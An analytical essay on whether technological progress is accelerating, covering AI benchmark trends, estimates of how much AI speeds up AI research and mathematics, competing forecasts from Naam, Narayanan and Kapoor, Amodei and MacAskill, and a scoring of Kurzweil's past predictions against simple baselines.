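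One big improvement can look like a faster trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis from the spring, reports that Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.86 times if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but at 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Both figures depended on one model, Claude Mythos Preview, which in April scored about 8 points more than Opus 4.6 had two months earlier.

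At the earlier pace of 15.5 points a year, two months would have brought 2.6 points, so by a rough calculation Mythos Preview added about 5.4 points more than usual. The supposed faster trend amounts to only 4.9 extra points between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, so in April this jump could explain the entire speed-up. By October it could explain only roughly two-fifths, because a year at 1.9 times the earlier pace adds about 14 extra points.

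Others have reached similar conclusions. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fitted the same scores with one jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that a single jump could explain the scores of the publicly released models alone, but not once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. So Anthropic's scores have probably both jumped and started growing faster.

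The field as a whole has accelerated less than Anthropic. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, close to the 1.5 suggested by the public records. Todd observes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic used to lag on the index, so catching up may explain part of the difference. He has also suggested that Mythos Preview might reflect an unusually large, one-off increase in training compute. METR is confident that faster growth in compute doesn't explain the current pace, but its reasons are redacted.

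### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's tentative guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. One way to check this is to ask how much faster researchers would have to work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve through both better algorithms and more training compute, and AI researchers speed up only the algorithms. Finding better algorithms also takes two inputs, labour and computing power for experiments. If those two matter equally, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of labour, and

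overall speed-up = s · √(labour speed-up) + (1 − s)

where s is the share of past progress that came from algorithms. If s is a half, doubling overall progress requires labour to become nine times as fast. If s is two-thirds, it has to become about six times as fast. Cotra's own range is four to nine, and she thinks the figure may now be nearer ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

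Estimates of what AI contributes vary widely. According to Cotra, Anthropic staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as fast. Anthropic reported that contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

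There is just as little agreement on how much faster labour must become to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that it would take about a fivefold increase. It also quotes an earlier statement by Anthropic that doubling progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company was then observing, or about fortyfold. If staff really are twelve times as fast, AI could easily have doubled progress by Redwood Research's figure but not by Anthropic's. METR's 80% is therefore plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it.

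Anthropic has also measured how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reported in September that Claude led 26% of the work, meaning that it did most of a task from general instructions while a person supervised. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), adds that this share was under 1% in February, that Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work in August, and that none of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, and Claude itself rated how automated each one was.

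The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months looks explosive partly because of where the threshold lies. If Claude was already doing nearly enough on many tasks to count as leading them, a modest improvement would move them all past the threshold at once. The share also can't keep growing at this rate, because it can't exceed 100%. As the table of bottlenecks shows, automating 26% of a process makes it at most 1.4 times as fast, although collaboration on the other tasks adds to this.

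OpenAI's figures show the same gap between activity and progress. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day worked by its human researchers. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that available computing power had also grown a lot. People still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI itself expects bottlenecks to make overall progress rise more slowly than these measures (*Research acceleration*, 2026).

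Judgement about what to try next may be one of those bottlenecks, and AI is improving at it too. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice was at least as good as the human researcher's in 51% of cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

### Mathematics and the other sciences

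Mathematics provides the clearest sign of a faster pace outside AI itself. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. Mathematicians solved one of them in the next 26 years. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and mathematicians using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

Luck is an unlikely explanation. If solutions arrived at random, at an average of one every 26 years, the chance of two coming within three months of each other during those 26 years would be about 1%. People are almost certainly solving famous mathematical problems more often than before, but only four of the seven are left, so this count can't keep accelerating.

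The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted on 6 October 2026 are harder to interpret. Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Mowshowitz put the number of problems OpenAI had given its model at about 4,000, so it made headway on around 9%. Because OpenAI posted the manuscripts all on one day, their number doesn't measure the daily rate of discovery, and much of the burst came from applying a new tool to a backlog built up over decades.

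A backlog can even make steady improvement look like a slowdown. If a better model each year solved 9.3% of whatever remained of those 4,000 problems, the totals for the first three years would be 372, 337 and 306. The rate would keep rising only if models improved faster than the remaining problems got harder, or if mathematicians posed valuable new ones.

Mathematics is also unusually easy to automate, because a computer can check a proof without anyone running an experiment. Biology depends more on experiments. By 2022, after half a century of laboratory work, scientists had determined the structures of about 190,000 proteins. That year Google DeepMind released predicted structures for about 200 million, roughly a thousand times as many. Drug approvals have not risen in the same way. The United States approved 59 new drugs in 2018, 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024.

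Drug development is slow enough that AI's benefit may not have appeared yet, but the length of trials limits how much AI can speed it up. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. If AI cuts discovery to one year, the total falls from twelve years to nine, which makes development only a third faster. AI could also raise the number of approved drugs without shortening any trial, by producing better candidates that fail less often.

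### The sceptical case

The technology writer Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but doubts that this feedback is strong enough to produce runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback would need to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. In the terms used above, λη/(1 − φ) would be only 0.1 to 0.2, but it has to exceed 1. He argues that laboratories need exponentially more resources to maintain their current pace of progress, and that they may need better AI just to offset harder problems.

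Naam also wrote in September that there were no signs of acceleration, but METR's findings and the November records have since weakened that claim. His argument about the loop doesn't depend on that claim, because AI can double the pace of research once without causing another doubling. Refuting his argument would require evidence that the growth rate kept rising after spending and computing power stopped accelerating.

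In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They separate progress in AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from the much slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. In fields such as medicine, safety rules slow adoption for good reasons. Their forecast would hold even if the methods improved far faster than they expect, so benchmark scores can't show whether they are right. The low rates of daily AI use at work support their view so far.

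### The case for a sharp rise

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the best-known optimistic forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He expects "powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and running in millions of copies, to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". He chose a factor of about ten rather than a thousand because experiments, clinical trials and institutions would still limit the pace.

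Amodei forecasts a one-time rise in the rate of progress, to about ten times its old level, where it then stays. Under Kurzweil's law, the rate would take 33 years to rise tenfold but would then keep climbing. Amodei could therefore be right about the next decade even if the law is false.

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the broader claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. Their main evidence is that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while they estimate that the amount of research AI could do grows about 25-fold a year.

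With growth that fast, the effect would be barely noticeable until shortly before it became overwhelming. If AI starts by doing 0.1% as much research as people do, total effort rises by about 2% in the first year and 59% in the second, then grows tenfold in the third. The lack of acceleration in the productivity figures is therefore weak evidence against forecasts of such growth.

Diminishing returns alone would not prevent a century of progress in a decade. Bloom and colleagues estimate that each advance in the American economy makes the next one much harder. On their estimate, raising TFP growth from 1.5% a year to 15% would require research effort to increase tenfold at once and then by about 50% a year, or roughly 1,600-fold over the decade. If AI research effort grew 25-fold a year, it would reach that level less than two and a half years after matching human effort.

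The calculation assumes that an hour of machine research can replace an hour of human research in every field, including those that depend on laboratories, factories and patients. The disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is mostly about that assumption. So far it has held best in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer takes little time or money.

### What each side expects by 2030

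These forecasts differ enough to be tested over the next few years. Only some of the forecasters give dates, so the table shows what their arguments imply for 2030.

| Forecaster | What 2030 should look like | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | AI has improved faster than almost any other technology, without a runaway explosion | Capability growth that keeps speeding up without faster growth in computing power or spending |
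| Narayanan and Kapoor | Much better models, but gradual change in most workplaces | Whole industries reorganised around AI within a few years |
| Amodei | About 30 years' worth of progress in biology, if powerful AI arrives in 2027 | Powerful AI in use for several years with no surge in effective treatments |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Possibly the early years of a century of progress in a decade | AI research effort growing many times over with little effect outside software |

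Some tests will come sooner. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps do nearly all of it by the end of that year. If that happens and the index still rises by only 20 to 30 points a year, the bottlenecks will have outweighed the feedback.

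## Scoring the forecasts made from the law

The forecasts for 2030 can't be scored yet, but the dates of many of Kurzweil's own predictions have passed. He says he uses the law mainly to time his inventions, so that the technology they depend on exists when he finishes them. If the law is good enough for that, forecasts made from it should also be more accurate than forecasts that assume past growth will continue.

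### How to score a prediction

A fair scorer takes dated statements exactly as written, decides in advance what would make each one true, and has several people rate them independently. The scorer then compares the forecasts' accuracy with that of a simple baseline, such as assuming unchanged growth, to see whether the forecaster did better.

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, followed all these steps except the last in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). He split the predictions for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false. According to *Assessing Kurzweil the gory details*, each volunteer got the statements in a different random order, so nobody could pick the easy ones. The volunteers had to ask whether someone who believed the statement in 1999 could have profited from it. They didn't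 give ambiguous wording the benefit of the doubt or mark predictions down for being obvious. Armstrong also gave Kurzweil two extra years, until 2011.

A second group, on the volunteering website Youtopia, rated almost the same statements but could choose which ones to rate. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 105 statements about 2019 for *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. He told raters to ignore the effects of Covid-19.

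| Who rated | Year predicted | Statements | Raters | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 9 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | – | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 34 | 24% | 65% |
| Kurzweil himself | 2009 | 147 | 1 | 86% | 2% |

In the first three rows, the remaining ratings were "cannot decide". In Kurzweil's own count, they were "partially correct".

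The forecasts for 2019 did much worse than those for 2009. That would happen if the law exaggerated the pace of change, because the error would grow with time. But twenty-year forecasts are harder for everyone, and Armstrong suspects that most people's 1999 predictions about 2019 would have been a lot worse than Kurzweil's.

### Why Kurzweil's count is so much higher

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counts 115 of his predictions as entirely correct and 12 as "essentially correct". His earlier count, reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, was 102 out of 108, or 94%.

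Much of the difference comes from how Kurzweil interprets his own predictions. He predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marks this correct partly because people carry phones in their pockets, and mentions jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. Someone reading the prediction in 1999 would have expected computers built into the clothing itself.

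Kurzweil also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard. This is true if music players and cameras count as computers, but not if only laptops do. He has a better case here, because the original passage describes devices that make phone calls and give directions.

There is also disagreement over how to score late forecasts. Kurzweil predicted a supercomputer capable of 20 quadrillion calculations per second by 2009, and defends the prediction on the grounds that IBM planned to switch one on in 2012. He argues that his critics thought such things were decades or centuries away, so a delay of a few years still leaves him essentially right. That is a fair answer to someone who said it would never happen, but a poor defence of the law, which is supposed to predict dates accurately.

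The score also depends on how raters divide the text into separate predictions. In his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted "intelligent roads" for long-distance travel by 2009, with local roads still mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's raters marked the first part false and the second true, so Kurzweil got credit for saying that local roads would stay mostly the same. Another reader, who required every part of a prediction to be right, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20% on a sample in which Armstrong had found about half the predictions true.

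Armstrong's figures are more believable than Kurzweil's, but Armstrong's raters knew whose predictions they were judging. One suggested check is to give some raters the opposite of each statement. If raters tend to agree with whatever they read, the share who accept a statement and the share who accept its opposite will add up to more than 100%.

The percentages also give every statement equal weight. The prediction for 2019 that raters judged most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. All five predictions that they unanimously called false concerned virtual reality, so one mistake counted five times.

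Kurzweil may be a better forecaster than other futurists, but they have done badly too. In *Futurist predictions*, the software engineer Dan Luu applies a stricter standard than Armstrong and rates Kurzweil 7% accurate and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%.

### Where the law helped

Kurzweil's record varies a lot by subject:

| Kind of prediction | Came true | Did not come true |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Lighter portable computers with no moving parts | Chips made of carbon nanotubes in common use by 2019 |
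| Software abilities | Neural networks in wide use by 2019 | Translating telephones in common use by 2009 |
| Everyday use | Databases that record most of what people do | Virtual reality often preferred to meeting in person by 2019 |
| Medicine and lifespan | Watches that monitor health | Life expectancy above 100 by 2019 |
| Nanotechnology | – | Self-replicating machines by about 2025 |

The law was most useful for predictions that needed little more than cheaper computing. A commenter on Armstrong's results thought Kurzweil had done better on software than on hardware or biology. Speech recognition and machine translation became good enough for ordinary conversation only a few years before 2019, and the methods available in 1999 gave little reason to expect that progress.

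Predictions about everyday use often failed even when the technology worked. Kurzweil expected most meetings and most teaching to take place remotely by 2019. Neither happened until 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. Trends in bandwidth and processing power could show when video calls would become practical, but not whether people would prefer them to meeting in person.

In medicine the errors were much larger. American life expectancy rose from 76.7 years in 1999 to 78.8 in 2019, a gain of about two years, when the forecast implied more than 23. *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reports that Kurzweil now expects ageing to stop being a one-way process within about a decade.

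Nanotechnology provides an unusually direct test of the claim that progress doubles every decade. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil describes a Nobel laureate who said that self-replicating molecular-scale machines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that they needed a century of progress at the 2000 rate, but replied that this much progress would take only 25 years. Kurzweil's date has passed and nobody has built such a machine, although the laureate could still turn out to be too pessimistic. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was still listing nanobots among the inventions to come.

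### Claims from 2001 that have come due

The 2001 essay contains several other dated claims:

| Claim | Due | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain, at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2010 | The record was 2.6 × 10¹⁵ in 2010 and passed 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2013 | False, three years late |
| Glasses and contact lenses write images onto the retina, and computers disappear into clothing | 2010 | Such displays remain rare | False |
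| Moore's law ends, with transistor features a few atoms wide | 2019 | Transistors per chip were still doubling every two years in 2022 | False |
| Computers read on their own and understand what they read | 2020 | GPT-3 learned from hundreds of billions of words, but its understanding was unreliable | Weakly true |
| $1,000 buys as much computing as a brain does | 2023 | The best AI chips were still more than 20 times short in 2025 | False |

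Kurzweil was too pessimistic about Moore's law. He couldn't use his theory to predict when one approach would replace another. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. Manufacturers now stack memory in layers, but processors still depend mainly on shrinking transistors.

Simple baselines would have done better:

| Measure | Kurzweil's forecast | If past growth had continued | Outcome |
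|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputer in 2010 (calculations per second) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1.9 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| US life expectancy in 2019 (years) | Over 100 | 80.3 | 78.8 |
| US economic growth in the 2010s (per year) | 14% | 3.5% | 2.3% |

The supercomputer baseline projects forward the growth in record speeds seen from 1993 to 2000, and the life expectancy baseline does the same with the trend from 1960 to 1999. For the economy, Kurzweil wrote that the underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. Starting from 3.5% a year, the rate he says policymakers then considered safe, growth would reach 7% in the 2000s and 14% in the 2010s. In all three cases, the baseline was closer to the actual outcome than Kurzweil's forecast, as it was for computing per dollar.

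His essay also said that recessions were likely to be "shallow and short lived". His 1999 book had predicted that the economy would still be expanding in 2009, but that year the United States was in its worst recession since the 1930s. The New Atlantis names this as its favourite of his failed predictions.

### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's most important forecast isn't due yet. He wrote in 1999 that by 2029 machines would routinely pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), which shares its title with Amodei's essay, quotes him making the stronger claim that AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do" by 2029.

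The weaker claim looks likely to come true. Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out the rules for his $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who said no machine would pass by 2029. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and seem at least as human as two of the three people. In September 2025, 524 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance of a pass at 85%, and models have improved greatly since then.

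Kurzweil has not accepted every claimed success. When a chatbot called Eugene Goostman supposedly passed a Turing test in 2014, he tried it himself and found it lacking, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

The stronger claim is harder to judge. AI can now solve mathematical problems that no person had managed to solve, but the best models still fall short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. "Everything" also includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing, where robots are much further behind. Given the progress of the past two years, AI could plausibly match humans at most desk work by 2029, but matching them at everything by then is much less certain.

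Kurzweil deserves credit for naming this date early and hardly changing it since. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by about 2060. In a similar survey a year later, after ChatGPT appeared, the date for a 50% chance was 2047, which is closer to his.

### Did the law produce the date?

A forecast can come true for the wrong reasons. Kurzweil expected that by the early 2020s $1,000 would buy as much computing power as a human brain has, and that the software would follow by 2029. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected the software to come from studying the brain, because the resolution of brain scans was doubling every year.

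His estimate of the brain's computing power was partly a guess, but the forecast depended mainly on his growth curve, which was too steep. Using that curve, he calculated in 2001 that the date would slip by only nine years if the brain does a thousand times as much computing as he assumed, and by 17 years if it does a million times as much. At the doubling time of 1.7 years measured for recent AI chips, those delays would be 17 and 34 years.

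AI has stayed close to Kurzweil's schedule largely because companies spent far more than $1,000. A brain that does 10¹⁶ calculations per second would do about 10²⁵ in thirty years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly twice that to train GPT-4, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. $1,000 worth of the best chips of 2025 would take about 700 years to do 10²⁵ calculations. The similarity between the brain's total and GPT-4's may be a coincidence, since nobody knows how much computing a brain does.

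The software also developed differently from the way Kurzweil favored. In 2001 he suggested that neural networks could learn by reading the world's literature, but he considered copying the brain's design the most compelling approach. Today's models learned mostly from text, not from brain scans. He was right that more computing would lead to much more capable AI, which is an important part of his argument. But ordinary exponential growth and very large budgets were enough to produce that improvement, so success in 2029 would not confirm that the growth rate itself keeps rising.

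### The Singularity in 2045

The 2045 forecast depends more on the curve. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, his estimate for all human brains combined. If people then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, the machines added each year would have a billion times humanity's computing power.

Getting from the best chips of 2025 to 10²⁶ takes another 37 doublings. At 1.7 years each, that is about 63 years, so the hardware would be available around 2088. Better algorithms could produce the same abilities much sooner, but the original calculation no longer supports a date of 2045.

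Kurzweil has kept the date of 2045, but the size of the predicted change has varied. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes him as expecting people to multiply their intelligence a billionfold by then. In September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* reported an increase of up to a millionfold. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, and neither comes with a way to measure the increase. Sanders notes that the Singularity has no agreed threshold, so Kurzweil and his critics could disagree in 2045 about whether it had happened.

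### Scoring the pessimists

The same rules should apply to those who expect slow progress. Gordon has a bet with Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the productivity J-curve. According to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if American labour productivity outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Gordon noted that it averaged only 1.1% in the 2010s. The stakes are $400, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace in *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that the bet was more about reputation.

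Gordon is losing, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth so far at 2.3% a year. Someone who had forecast the long-run average of 2.2% would have beaten him. Brynjolfsson will win if productivity grows by more than about 0.8% a year from now on, but that wouldn't prove that chatbots caused the improvement. His colleague Daniel Rock thinks the gains so far probably come from the machine learning of the 2010s.

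Sceptics about AI have a mixed record too. Kapor will probably lose his bet. Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil under the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away", although superhuman AI had already arrived in mathematics. His argument that fast computing need not produce fast economic growth has held up much better. The dark age that Huebner predicted for 2024 didn't arrive, and Modis's next milestone came ten years earlier than he predicted.

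Counting right and wrong forecasts doesn't show how far off each one was. Gordon expected productivity to grow by 1.3% a year, about one percentage point below the actual rate since 2019. If economic growth had doubled every decade, as Kurzweil predicted, it would now be 28% a year, but American business output has grown by 2.7% a year since the end of 2019.
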